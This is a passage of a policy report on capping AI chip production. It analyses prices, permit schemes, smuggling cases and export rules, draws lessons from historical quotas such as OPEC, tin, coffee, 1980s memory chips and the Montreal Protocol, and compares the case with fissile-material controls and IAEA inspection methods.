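| Total gap | $315 billion | $368 billion | $245 billion |

Some of today's gap pays for chip design, and some reflects Nvidia's lead over competitors, which would let it charge well above cost even if chips were plentiful. The cap itself adds $35,000 per package in the first case and $14,500 in the second.

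If a cap halved chip production, the industry's profits would rise by $53 billion with a demand elasticity of 1 and fall by $70 billion with an elasticity of 2. They would stay the same at about 1.24. The true elasticity is uncertain and probably rises over time. In the first year of a cap, AI companies would have half-built data centres to fill and customers to serve, so they would pay almost any price. Later they could turn to gaming cards or write more efficient software.

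Freezing production at the current level could raise prices as much as cutting it. If buyers would want 2.5 times as many chips next year at today's price, a freeze would raise the price to $87,500 with an elasticity of 1 and to about $55,300 with an elasticity of 2.

### Prices and queues in 2026

AI chips are already scarce without a cap. The Washington think tank CNAS reports in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) that chip production has replaced electricity as the tightest limit on new AI computing. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for its advanced processes was about three times what it could supply. By the following spring, customers had booked its two-nanometre capacity through 2028 and reserved all the output of a planned fab in Arizona before construction began. TSMC reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity.

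The rental price of a chip normally falls as better ones arrive, but CNAS found that the H100 cost more to rent in 2026 than it had several years earlier. In mid-October, an index of transactions put it at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Blackwell prices have climbed faster. One index put the B200, a Blackwell chip, at about $4.40 an hour in January and just over $5 in March. A different measure put it at $9.52 in late November (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). Measures for the same chip can differ by more than a quarter, so the size of the increase is approximate.

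Chip designers and their suppliers collect much of the rent. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October, with a gross margin of 74.8% and an operating profit of $77.5 billion. TSMC's gross margin was about 62% at the end of 2025. Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71–72% in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The expected fall may mean that suppliers such as the memory makers are taking a larger share, though the move to Rubin could also explain it.

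Neither TSMC nor Nvidia seems to charge as much as buyers would pay. TSMC reserves capacity for reliable customers such as Apple, even at lower prices. A B200 rented out at $9.52 an hour all year would bring in about $83,000, more than twice the chip's assumed price. The owner also has to pay for the server, the building and the electricity, but a place near the front of Nvidia's queue is clearly valuable. Under a cap, chip designers that kept prices below the market level would be choosing which AI companies got that benefit.

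### Who would receive the rent?

Governments could give producers fixed quotas, auction permits, tax each chip, or give permits away and let companies trade them. The last column of the table below shows how much a producer would gain by making one package in secret rather than legally. Under fixed quotas, the comparison is with not making the package at all. The column assumes that the price doubles and that a permit or the tax costs $35,000.

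| Method | Who receives the added rent | Gain from one secret package |
|---|---|---|
| Free quotas, no trading | Quota holders | $61,250 |
| Auctioned permits | Governments | $35,000 |
| Tax on each chip | Governments | $35,000 |
| Free permits with trading | The first holders | $35,000 |

Cheating is most profitable under fixed quotas, because a company that has used up its quota has no legal way to make another chip. If it can buy a permit, cheating saves it only the price of the permit. But a company with a free quota has more to lose if inspectors catch it and the regulator takes the quota away. Fines would have to rise with prices under any of these methods. If prices doubled, the 126,000 hidden packages in the earlier example would be worth $8.8 billion instead of $4.4 billion.

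A tax is the least suitable of the four because it fixes the price and leaves the quantity to the market. Suppose governments wanted to halve output, assumed an elasticity of 1 and set the tax at $35,000. If the elasticity turned out to be 2, output would fall by three-quarters, to 3 million packages. In the opposite case, a tax of $14,500 with a true elasticity of 1 would leave output at 8.5 million. Governments would also have to keep raising the tax as demand grew. (These figures assume that sellers pass on the whole tax. Nvidia could absorb much of it and still make money, which would weaken the tax further.)

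Auctions would control the quantity and raise $210 billion a year in the first case and $87 billion in the second. Either sum would cover the $6.8 billion a year that fabs might need for lost wafer orders, and could pay for much of what Taiwan and South Korea would want in return for their consent. But the producing countries would have to agree on how to divide the revenue. A rich AI company might also buy permits and leave them unused to hold back its rivals, so regulators would need to limit how many permits each company could hold and for how long.

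Existing permit markets often begin by giving permits away. Bornstein and Bedi, who propose a trading system for the computation that companies use to run AI, not for chip output, review how carbon markets distribute their permits. The European Union, China, California and South Korea have all given permits away, partly to stop companies from moving to places with laxer rules. Under "grandfathering", a company receives permits for a fixed fraction of its past emissions. A chip cap that did the same with past output would reward the companies that had produced the most, and companies would raise output in the base year if they knew the year in advance. Under "benchmarking", a company's permits depend on how much it produces and on a standard for how cleanly it should produce it. This works for steel because the regulator wants to cut carbon without cutting steel production, but it would not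 work for a cap on chip production itself.

Who profits would also depend on whether governments gave free quotas to packaging plants or to chip designers. If TSMC's packaging plants held the quotas, TSMC could raise its prices enough to take much of Nvidia's margin. If the designers held them, Nvidia would keep the margin and could decide which plants got the work. Taiwan would presumably prefer the first arrangement and the United States the second.

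### Companies that profit from a cap

Companies that receive free quotas could become the strongest defenders of a cap. New York limited its taxis in 1937 with permits called medallions, which cost $10 at first and traded for more than $1 million by 2014. Medallion owners then fought the ride-hailing companies that were making their permits less valuable. Nvidia or SK Hynix might report competitors that exceeded their quotas and lobby against letting new producers in. They would also resist a looser cap, even if governments came to think that AI was safe enough for one. This support depends on the elasticity of demand, since few chip companies would support a cap that lowered the industry's total profits.

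Auctions would give chipmakers little reason to defend the cap, but finance ministries would get used to the revenue. Owners of existing chips would gain under all four methods, because their chips would become more valuable and no permit scheme would take any of that gain. The five largest cloud companies, which own most of the world's AI computing power, would gain most. But they would also pay more for every new chip, so their support for a cap would depend on how fast they still wanted to grow.

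### Estimates and cases of smuggling

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, estimates that 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were diverted to China in 2024. It gives no method, but the number matches the middle estimate of a 2025 CNAS report, which gave a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. That fits the 2024 figure only if smuggling grew quickly in 2025 or shifted to more powerful chips.

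Smugglers' mark-ups are hard to verify, but the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that Chinese buyers were paying about 50% more than American buyers for servers with eight B200s. If a cap doubled the American price of a $35,000 chip and the mark-up stayed at 50%, the smuggler's margin would grow from $17,500 to $35,000, while the cost of false paperwork and freight would hardly change.

The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say Commerce began investigating it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company's site. Singapore had opened its own investigation in February 2025, over possible false declarations connected with server purchases (Greenwood and Cameron, *Trump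 Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia totalled $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Commerce later paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request. Nobody had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia by 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

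The two departments count 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, involving chips worth billions of dollars. These cases probably cover only part of the trade, since the estimate for 2024 alone is at least $5 billion.

Chinese companies can also use American chips without smuggling them. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of Aivres, a Californian server maker owned by the Chinese company Inspur. The United States put Inspur on its trade blacklist in 2023 but left Aivres off. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, including more than $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. Customers such as ByteDance and Alibaba ended up using the servers.

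### The November 2026 rule

The American government responded with a rule that took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from getting round export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Large data centres that serve Chinese companies need a licence, and Morrison Foerster explains that this also applies if they take on those customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

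The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Commerce Secretary considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule should make the Aivres route much harder to use, but preventing diversion takes regulators a lot of work, because they have to find out who owns each customer, and who its own customers are, for as long as the chips keep running.

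### Diversion is different from overproduction

A production cap would require less of regulators. Factories had recorded every chip in these cases, so under a cap each would already have counted against someone's quota. Smuggling a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen doesn't change how many exist. Only a chip made above quota would breach the cap, and making one requires the help of a factory, where inspectors can compare the records of several companies.

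Whether a shipment counts as diversion also depends on the export law at the time. After the Bureau of Industry and Security reopened H200 sales to China in January 2026, a shipment that would have been contraband a few months earlier could be a licensed export. A change in export law could not legalize a chip made above a production quota.

A cap by itself would raise prices everywhere. It would not create a reason to smuggle, because smugglers need prices to differ between buyers. Export controls and exemptions create those differences. If governments let university scientists buy 120,000 Blackwell packages, roughly 1% of 2026 output, at $35,000 each when everyone else paid $70,000, the universities could resell them for a profit of $4.2 billion.

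Diversion would still matter if an agreement used a cap to lengthen breakout time, because hidden chips shorten it. CNAS says smuggling does more harm when supply is fixed, because each diverted chip leaves one fewer for legitimate buyers. It recommends the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exported AI chips to verify their location. It also recommends a rule allowing only approved chip designers to buy HBM. The HBM rule would also help enforce a production cap, because anyone secretly making chip packages would need HBM.

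### Hoarding, repairing and renting

If governments announced a cap a year before it began, anyone who expected prices to double would try to buy early. Chipmakers saw a similar rush in the shortage after the Covid-19 pandemic, when customers ordered the same chips twice to be sure of getting some. The makers expanded to meet those orders and were left with idle capacity and heavy losses.

In 2026, hoarding could not raise output much at first, because TSMC's three-nanometre lines were already running at or above full capacity. It would mostly raise prices and move chips to the companies with the most cash. With a longer warning, producers could add capacity and build up stocks before the deadline. Large buyers already commit far in advance. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer. A sudden cap would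 make many of those contracts impossible to fulfil.

Governments could reduce hoarding by basing quotas on a year that had already ended and by applying the cap from the day they announced it. Counting chips when they leave the packaging plant would also help, because a stockpile of dies or HBM would be worth little without permits to package it. Finished chips bought before the announcement would remain outside the cap.

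Owners would also keep old chips longer. An H100 and its share of the server and cooling draw about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs roughly 11 cents an hour at industrial electricity prices. If the chip rents for $2.74 an hour, the owner has no reason to switch it off unless a better chip needs the space or the power. Meta has already said it will run some older data centres longer than planned because it can't get enough new servers. Repair would also become more worthwhile. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing restricted Nvidia chips, and one of them could repair up to 500 a month. Keeping chips in use longer would add a great deal to the installed stock, even if output were frozen.

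Higher rental prices would also encourage owners to lease chips that now sit idle. If the average chip went from working 60% of the time to 80%, the same stock would do a third more computing. Bornstein and Bedi also expect scarcity to encourage better software, and argue that export controls pushed DeepSeek to develop its unusually efficient models. None of these responses would breach a production cap, but together they could offset much of its effect in the first years.

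## Why have some international production quotas held and others collapsed?

Most international quotas have collapsed because high prices attracted producers outside the agreement, or because members could not agree on their shares. The major exception is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which countries stopped making nearly all the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. AI chips come from even fewer companies than those chemicals did, but they have no cheap substitute, and governments do not agree that the chips are harmful.

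### The incentive to cheat

A quota raises the price, which gives each producer a reason to exceed its share while the others keep to theirs. In the earlier example, a cap halves output to 6 million packages and the price doubles to $70,000. Suppose six producers each make a million packages at a cost of $8,750 a package, and buyers' total spending stays the same. Each producer makes a profit of $61.3 billion. If one of them makes another 100,000 packages, the price falls to about $68,900. Its profit rises by $4.9 billion, and the other five together lose $5.7 billion. But if all six make the extra 100,000, the price falls to about $63,600 and each earns $0.9 billion less than if they had all kept to the quota.

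Producers who expect to deal with each other for years can sometimes escape this trap. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, review the theory and the historical record. In the simplest model, a cheater takes the whole industry's profit for one period, after which cooperation ends for good. An honest producer gets an equal share of that profit in every period. With n producers, honesty pays if

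n ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − δ)

where δ is the value today of a dollar received one period later. At an interest rate of 10% a year, cooperation can survive among at most 11 producers if the others take a year to notice cheating, but among 126 if they notice within a month. Chipmakers would be less tempted than the model implies, because none of them has enough spare capacity to take over the whole market at once.

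Quotas should hold best when there are few producers, who can see what the others make and punish cheating. It also helps if producers outside the agreement can't expand and buyers refuse output above the quota. In the studies that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed, the average cartel lasted about five years, but many broke up within a year and some lasted decades. New competitors and failed bargaining ended more of them than cheating did.

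*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein 2011) reports that cartels with a plan for handling changes in demand were less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, though retaliation may be as much a symptom of a failing cartel as a cause. This evidence comes mostly from companies that fixed prices, often illegally, and governments may behave differently.

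Governments' own record is no better. The World Bank's *Commodity Markets Outlook* (2025) lists more than 20 agreements and cartels for goods other than oil before the Second World War and seven afterwards, all of which collapsed. Some of the early ones succeeded at a limited task. For example, copper exporters used quotas to sell off their surplus after the First World War and disbanded in 1924.

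### OPEC

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) was founded in 1960 but did not set production quotas until 1982. It decides by consensus, so every member has a veto, as the United States and China would under the MIRI draft.

OPEC's members have seldom kept to their quotas. Colgan's *The Emperor Has No Clothes* found that OPEC as a whole exceeded its quota 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009. The nine main members exceeded their quotas by an average of 10%, or 1.8 million barrels a day. Countries that joined OPEC also increased production about as fast in the five years after joining as in the five years before. Colgan concludes that OPEC has little or no effect on its members' output and survives because membership brings prestige.

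*OPEC paper tiger new study says yes*, a critique from the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that countries may join OPEC because their production is already growing, and that their production might have grown even faster if they hadn't joined. OPEC may also set quotas low because it expects cheating. These objections weaken the claim that OPEC has no effect, but they are not evidence that its members obey their quotas.

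Discipline in OPEC has depended on Saudi Arabia. In the early 1980s it acted as "swing producer", cutting its own output to support the price. High prices reduced demand and paid for new oil fields in Alaska and the North Sea. According to the World Bank's *Set up to fail?*, Saudi output had fallen by almost two-thirds by 1985. The country then raised production by more than 40% within a year, and by April 1986 oil cost less than $8 a barrel. The low price hurt all oil sellers, not only the members that had cheated on their quotas.

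OPEC has been more effective in emergencies. In 2016 it formed a wider alliance, OPEC+, with Russia and other producers. When the Covid-19 pandemic sharply reduced demand for oil in 2020, the alliance agreed to cut production by 9.7 million barrels a day, and prices recovered.

That alliance is now in trouble. The United Arab Emirates, OPEC's third-largest producer, announced its departure in April 2026 after more than 50 years (Axios' *UAE leaves OPEC to pursue "accelerated" production* (2026)). It had spent heavily on expansion and could produce 4.85 million barrels a day, but it saw itself as one of the most constrained members, according to Argus Media's *UAE calls time on Opec to chart its own path*. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were the only members with enough spare capacity to influence the market (JPT's *UAE to exit OPEC after 60 years citing new market reality*).

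OPEC+ had planned to base its 2027 quotas on its first review of how much each member can produce. The review put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day. Iraq says this is too low and has threatened to leave unless it gets a larger quota. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that the dispute delayed the plan, possibly until June 2027. The current targets, unchanged since September, hardly matter for now because the Iran war has disrupted exports and left most Gulf members pumping well below them (MEED, *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady*, 2026).

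Basing quotas on capacity gives every member a reason to build more capacity, so it would be a serious mistake in a chip cap meant to lengthen breakout time.

### Tin

The International Tin Agreement, first negotiated in 1954 between producing and consuming countries, set a floor and a ceiling for the price of tin. A manager bought tin for a buffer stock when the price approached the floor and sold it when the price approached the ceiling. If that was not enough, the governing council could declare a "control period" and limit the total tonnage that members exported.

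The International Tin Agreement raised and steadied tin prices for years, which eventually ruined it. Thoburn's *The tin industry since the collapse of the International Tin Agreement* describes how Brazil, which was not a member, became the dominant low-cost producer. Drinks companies also switched from tinplate to aluminium cans. In 1982 the agreement's council cut members' exports by 15%, and later by more than a third, but non-members kept expanding and smugglers moved members' tin through Singapore.

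The tin council's manager kept buying tin with borrowed money until the money ran out on 24 October 1985. By then the council had borrowed more than £900 million (McFadden 2017, in *The Collapse of Tin*). The average tin price was 47% lower in 1986 than in 1985 (MetalCharts, *Tin Price in 1986*), and many mines closed. *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (1986) concludes that such agreements need realistic prices and control of a high proportion of production. Producers tried again without the consuming countries, but failed because of sales from Brazil and China.

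The body running a chip cap could not go bankrupt this way, because it would not have to buy surplus chips to defend a price. But chips made by producers outside the agreement would still add to the computing power the cap was meant to limit.

### Coffee

The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 had a better method of enforcement. Its 42 exporting members accepted export quotas, and the main importing countries helped to police them. As the legal scholar Bilder explains, every shipment from a member needed a certificate of origin, and importing members refused any member's coffee that arrived without one. The certificates also let the coffee organisation add up each country's exports and detect violations, according to a report by the US Senate Finance Committee. American law also allowed the president to limit coffee imports from non-members, which made staying outside the agreement less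 attractive.

Importing countries agreed to pay more for coffee largely for political reasons. The World Bank says the United States wanted to stabilise Central America and European governments wanted to help their former colonies.

The main gap in the coffee quotas was that they covered only exports to importing members, as the economist Coggins notes. Producers sold their surplus to other countries, often at large discounts, and some of it ended up in the controlled market as "tourist coffee". Importing members resented paying more than outsiders did for the same beans.

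In July 1989 the members of the International Coffee Agreement suspended its quotas because the main producers could not agree on how to divide them. Coffee prices fell by 40%. The World Bank also blames Vietnam's rise as an exporter, but Vietnam was still a small producer in 1989, so the dispute over shares explains the timing better. By 1992 coffee was cheaper than at any time in the previous twenty years, and 28 producing countries formed their own association in 1993 to hold back supply (Foli (2015), in *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability*). Without importing countries to enforce the limits, that effort also failed, and the association closed in 2002.

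Certificates would suit AI chips much better than they suited coffee, because each chip package could carry a serial number, whereas coffee beans look alike. If the five largest cloud companies refused unregistered packages, a cheating factory would lose most of its possible customers. But a government that had ordered the extra production would probably want to keep the chips for itself.

### Japanese memory chips

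Governments have tried to manage chip output before. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies made most of the world's DRAM, and American makers accused them of selling it below cost. In the Semiconductor Agreement of September 1986, Japan promised to prevent sales below cost in the United States and other countries, and to help foreign companies sell more chips in Japan. The US government calculated a minimum price for each Japanese company from that company's costs.

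The agreement set no production quotas. But Japanese companies still had too much capacity to keep prices up, so early in 1987 the Japanese trade ministry, MITI, asked them to cut production of the standard 256-kilobit chip by about 10%, and it asked for a similar cut that spring. These requests, known as "administrative guidance", had no legal force, but companies that depended on MITI's goodwill generally followed them. The US government still thought Japan was doing too little, and in April 1987 it put tariffs of 100% on about $300 million of Japanese goods, including some computers and televisions.

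By 1988 DRAM was scarce, and prices had at least doubled from their lows. The Japanese companies that the agreement was supposed to restrain made very large profits. American computer makers, who had no say in the agreement, complained bitterly. Economists disagree about how much of the price rise MITI caused, since demand for computers was growing fast and factories were switching to a new generation of chips.

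The high prices also rescued South Korea's chipmakers, which the agreement did not cover. Samsung had entered the DRAM business in 1983 and lost heavily on it until prices recovered. A successor agreement dropped the minimum prices in 1991. By 1992 Samsung was the world's largest DRAM maker. Samsung and the company now called SK Hynix were among the newcomers that benefited when governments restrained the leading chipmakers of the 1980s. Today they are two of the three companies that would have to accept a limit on HBM.

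This is the closest precedent for a chip cap, and it offers evidence both for and against one. A government with good contacts in a concentrated industry reduced output within months, without inspectors or a treaty. But an outsider with state support overtook the leaders in about six years. China's chipmakers would need about as long if they stayed outside a cap and doubled their output every year.

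### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The original 1987 agreement froze production and consumption of the main CFCs near their 1986 levels and required industrial countries to halve them by 1998. Later amendments banned them in industrial countries from 1996 and in developing countries from 2010.

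Several of its rules could carry over to chips:

- The base year had already ended when governments signed, as a chip cap's should. A special clause let a country add the output of plants already under construction, which suited the Soviet Union. Japan might want something similar for Rapidus.
- The limits applied to a weighted total, in which each chemical counted according to how much ozone it could destroy. A cap on total TPP would work in the same way.
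- Companies could transfer production allowances between countries within limits, so they could close inefficient plants without reducing total supply.

Two other provisions persuaded reluctant countries to join. Members could not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members, who therefore risked losing both suppliers and customers. A fund paid for by industrial countries covered the extra costs of poorer ones, and has approved more than $4 billion since 1991. In 1999 it agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC plants over ten years. Every member of the United Nations has now joined the protocol, so no country is left outside it to supply the chemicals legally.

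The protocol still had trouble with smuggling and illegal production. In the mid-1990s, when industrial countries had banned CFCs but developing countries could still make them, smugglers brought thousands of tonnes a year into the United States and Europe. A more serious violation came to light in 2018. Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2010, but scientists measuring the atmosphere found that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012. Later measurements traced at least about half of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers were using CFC-11 because it was cheap. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

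This was a success for the protocol, but a chip agreement could not rely on the same kind of evidence, because undeclared chips don't leak into the air as CFCs eventually do, where anyone can sample them. The violation also went unnoticed for about five years. The extra emissions, roughly 4% of the world's peak, delayed the recovery of the ozone layer only slightly. But if a cap froze chip output at 30 million H100-equivalents a year, 4% would be 1.2 million, enough to complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about 24 days.

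### How AI chips compare

| | Producers | Visibility of output | Punishment | Outside supply | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil (OPEC) | About a dozen countries, plus partners | Fair | Saudi Arabia floods the market | Large, including American shale oil | Opposed |
| Tin | 7 exporting countries | Fair, with smuggling | Weak | Brazil and China, and aluminium | 18 importing members |
| Coffee | 42 exporting countries | Good for sales to members | Importers refuse excess coffee | New growers; sales to non-members also escaped the quotas | Importing members policed the quotas |
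| Memory chips, 1986 | A few Japanese companies | Good | American tariffs | South Korea | Computer makers opposed |
| CFCs | A few dozen companies | Reports, checked against the atmosphere | Trade restrictions and loss of aid | Almost none once every country had joined | Switched to substitutes |
| AI chips | One dominant foundry and three HBM makers | Good, but only with inspectors | Loss of machines and servicing | China, if it stays out | Few, and mostly American |

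The small number of AI chip producers would help a cap hold, as would the ability to punish any that break it. A chipmaker that broke the cap would still need ASML's engineers, whereas an oil producer that leaves OPEC can keep pumping from its own wells. Producers outside the cap would supply few chips at first. There are few enough buyers that they could help enforce the cap, but the American government would have to make them do it, and it wants them to have more chips.

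The Montreal Protocol also differed from the other four agreements in that it was meant to limit a harm rather than defend a price. The other four failed when outsiders or substitutes brought the price down, but cheap substitutes helped the protocol. Once companies could cool a refrigerator with another chemical, they had little reason to make CFCs illegally. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, came to support international limits, partly because it expected to sell the replacements. AI companies have nothing comparable to switch to, and the reward for making an extra chip will probably grow as AI becomes more useful.

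OPEC's main punishment for members that exceed their quotas is to flood the market with oil. Countries that capped AI chip production to limit harm could not respond the same way, because making more chips would add to the danger. They would have to withhold machines, parts or trade from the country that broke its quota, as members of the Montreal Protocol could.

Production limits can also last because they are loose. China, which makes 60% of the world's aluminium, introduced a ceiling on production in 2017 to contain emissions. The World Bank reported in October 2025 that output was only then approaching the ceiling, so producers had not yet had to give up much output.

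The Montreal Protocol on ozone was also easier to keep because cutting CFCs appeared worthwhile for the United States even if other countries did nothing. An American government study in the 1980s estimated that the skin cancers prevented would justify the cost. A country that makes fewer AI chips on its own gets much less protection, because a dangerous system built elsewhere could still harm it. A chip cap would therefore depend more than the Protocol did on each government's confidence that the others were complying.

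## Is a ban on producing fissile material a good model?

The proposed ban on producing fissile material is a poor model for a chip agreement. Governments have discussed the ban since 1993 but have barely begun to negotiate it, largely because it might not cover existing stocks. A cap on AI chips would cause a similar dispute between countries with many chips and countries with few. Nuclear inspections are a good model, because inspectors have spent decades learning to track nuclear material through working plants, and many of their methods would suit a fab.

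### Why limit the material?

Fissile material can sustain the chain reaction in a nuclear explosion. The two main kinds are highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium, and no country can build a nuclear weapon without one of them. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 5% or less, while HEU contains at least 20% and weapon designers usually want over 90%. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*, enrichment is the main barrier to making uranium for weapons. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant must separate it chemically from the spent fuel.

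The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium enriched below 20%. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* explains that these figures allow for losses in manufacturing. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high, so a kilogram of plutonium might be enough for an explosive.

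The world already has far more fissile material than its present arsenals need. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from an international panel of independent experts, puts the material in weapons or available for them at about 1,100 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 140 tonnes of plutonium. That is about 58,000 significant quantities, each roughly the amount needed for one bomb, compared with about 12,200 existing warheads. A ban on new production would therefore leave the largest nuclear powers free to build many more weapons.

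### The treaty that never got started

In December 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a verifiable treaty to ban the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons. The task went to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which now has 65 members and decides by consensus. Its members disagreed about whether the treaty should also cover existing stocks. In March 1995 a Canadian ambassador, Gerald Shannon, got them to accept a mandate that left the question open and let any delegation raise it once negotiations began.

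Negotiations on a Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty barely began. A committee of the Conference on Disarmament met for a few weeks in August 1998 and lapsed at the end of the session. The conference's members agreed to try again in May 2009, but Pakistan blocked the start. China had earlier held up negotiations by seeking parallel talks on weapons in space, as had the United States by arguing in 2004 that nobody could verify the treaty effectively.

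According to Pacific Forum, Pakistan considers a treaty that only stops future production discriminatory and thinks it would upset the balance of power in South Asia. South Africa also expressed doubts about such a treaty in 2014 (Reaching Critical Will's *Japan assumes the CD presidency*). Cuba abstained on a decision about the treaty in 2025 because it thought a production ban was not enough, according to a United Nations transcript.

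The figures behind Pakistan's complaint show either country ahead, depending on what counts as stock. Pakistan has about 280 significant quantities of HEU and plutonium for weapons, while India has about 90, all of it plutonium. But India also keeps about 10 tonnes of plutonium from power reactors, or 1,250 significant quantities, outside international inspection. India intends this material for reactor fuel, but it could also be used in weapons.

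The deadlock continued in 2026. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints decisions from 2022 and 2024 in which the Conference acknowledged a "longstanding impasse" over starting negotiations on any subject. Pakistan took over the presidency in August, and its representative said the Conference was no more at fault than a bus whose passengers cannot agree on a destination (APP's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026)). Eighteen countries and the European Union still pressed for the treaty in a working paper, the United Nations' *Towards a treaty banning the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons*. But at the Non-Proliferation Treaty review that spring, negotiators removed or weakened a passage on dismantling or converting fissile-material plants, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review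 Conference*.

### Countries that stopped without a treaty

Most of the large nuclear powers stopped producing fissile material for weapons anyway. The dates and stocks below come from an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's (2026) chapter in *World nuclear forces*. The last two columns show tonnes in weapons or available for them.

| Country | HEU production | Military plutonium production | HEU | Plutonium |
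|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Stopped 1992 | Stopped 1988 | 361 | 38.4 |
| Russia | Stopped for weapons 1988 | Stopped 2010 | 672 | 88 |
| United Kingdom | Stopped 1962 | Stopped 1995 | 22 | 3.2 |
| France | Stopped 1996 | Stopped 1992 | 25 | 6 |
| China | Stopped 1987 | Stopped 1991 | 14 | 2.9 |
| India | Continuing, for submarines | Continuing | None | 0.7 |
| Pakistan | Continuing | Continuing | 5.5 | 0.6 |
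| Israel | Unknown | Continuing | 0.3 | 0.9 |

North Korea can produce both materials, but estimates of its HEU vary widely.

The first four countries have publicly declared that they will not produce more fissile material for weapons. China has not, and an American representative complained about this in Geneva, according to *Strat View 2026* (2026) from CISS, a Pakistani think tank. China is also building two reprocessing plants in Gansu province that could each handle 200 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which would yield about four tonnes of plutonium, more than China's entire military stock. The plants may serve only its civilian reactors, but China has not reported its civilian plutonium for any year since 2016 (IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026)).

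These halts are weak evidence that governments would accept a chip cap. The United States and Russia stopped production when they had more material than they could use, so they gave up very little. India and Pakistan, which want more, have kept producing it. Old stocks also remain useful. IPFM reports that France plans to make new warheads, as needed, from material it recovered when it shrank its arsenal in the 1990s. In 2025 the United States ended a programme to dispose of surplus plutonium, and Russia formally left a joint disposal agreement.

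### How inspectors check a plant

A country under IAEA inspection first declares its nuclear plants and hands over their designs, which inspectors compare with the actual pipes and tanks. The operator keeps accounts of all nuclear material and regularly balances them:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors weigh containers and analyse their own samples to check the operator's figures. With perfect measurements and no losses, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of material would be zero. But a reprocessing plant dissolves fuel in acid and pumps the liquid through a complex network of pipes, so nobody can measure its plutonium exactly.

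Japan's Rokkasho plant shows how much measurement error matters. The plant, which its owner now plans to open in 2027, would process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year at full capacity. That fuel would contain about eight tonnes of plutonium, or 1,000 significant quantities. Planners usually assume a measurement error of 1% at such a plant, which is 80 kg of plutonium a year. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a loss and only a 5% chance of a false alarm, the loss has to be about 3.3 times the error. With yearly accounts alone, they could therefore reliably detect only a loss of 264 kg or more, which is 33 significant quantities. If they balanced the accounts every month, the threshold would fall to about 22 kg, still nearly three significant quantities.

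Such errors can hide real losses. At the British reprocessing plant Thorp, a broken pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 160 kg of plutonium into a sealed chamber. Operators discovered the leak in April 2005, at least eight months after it began.

Inspectors seal containers and equipment and install cameras to show whether anyone moves material between visits. They also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and analyse the dust. If an operator claims to make only reactor fuel, a few particles of weapon-grade uranium are strong evidence that the claim is false.

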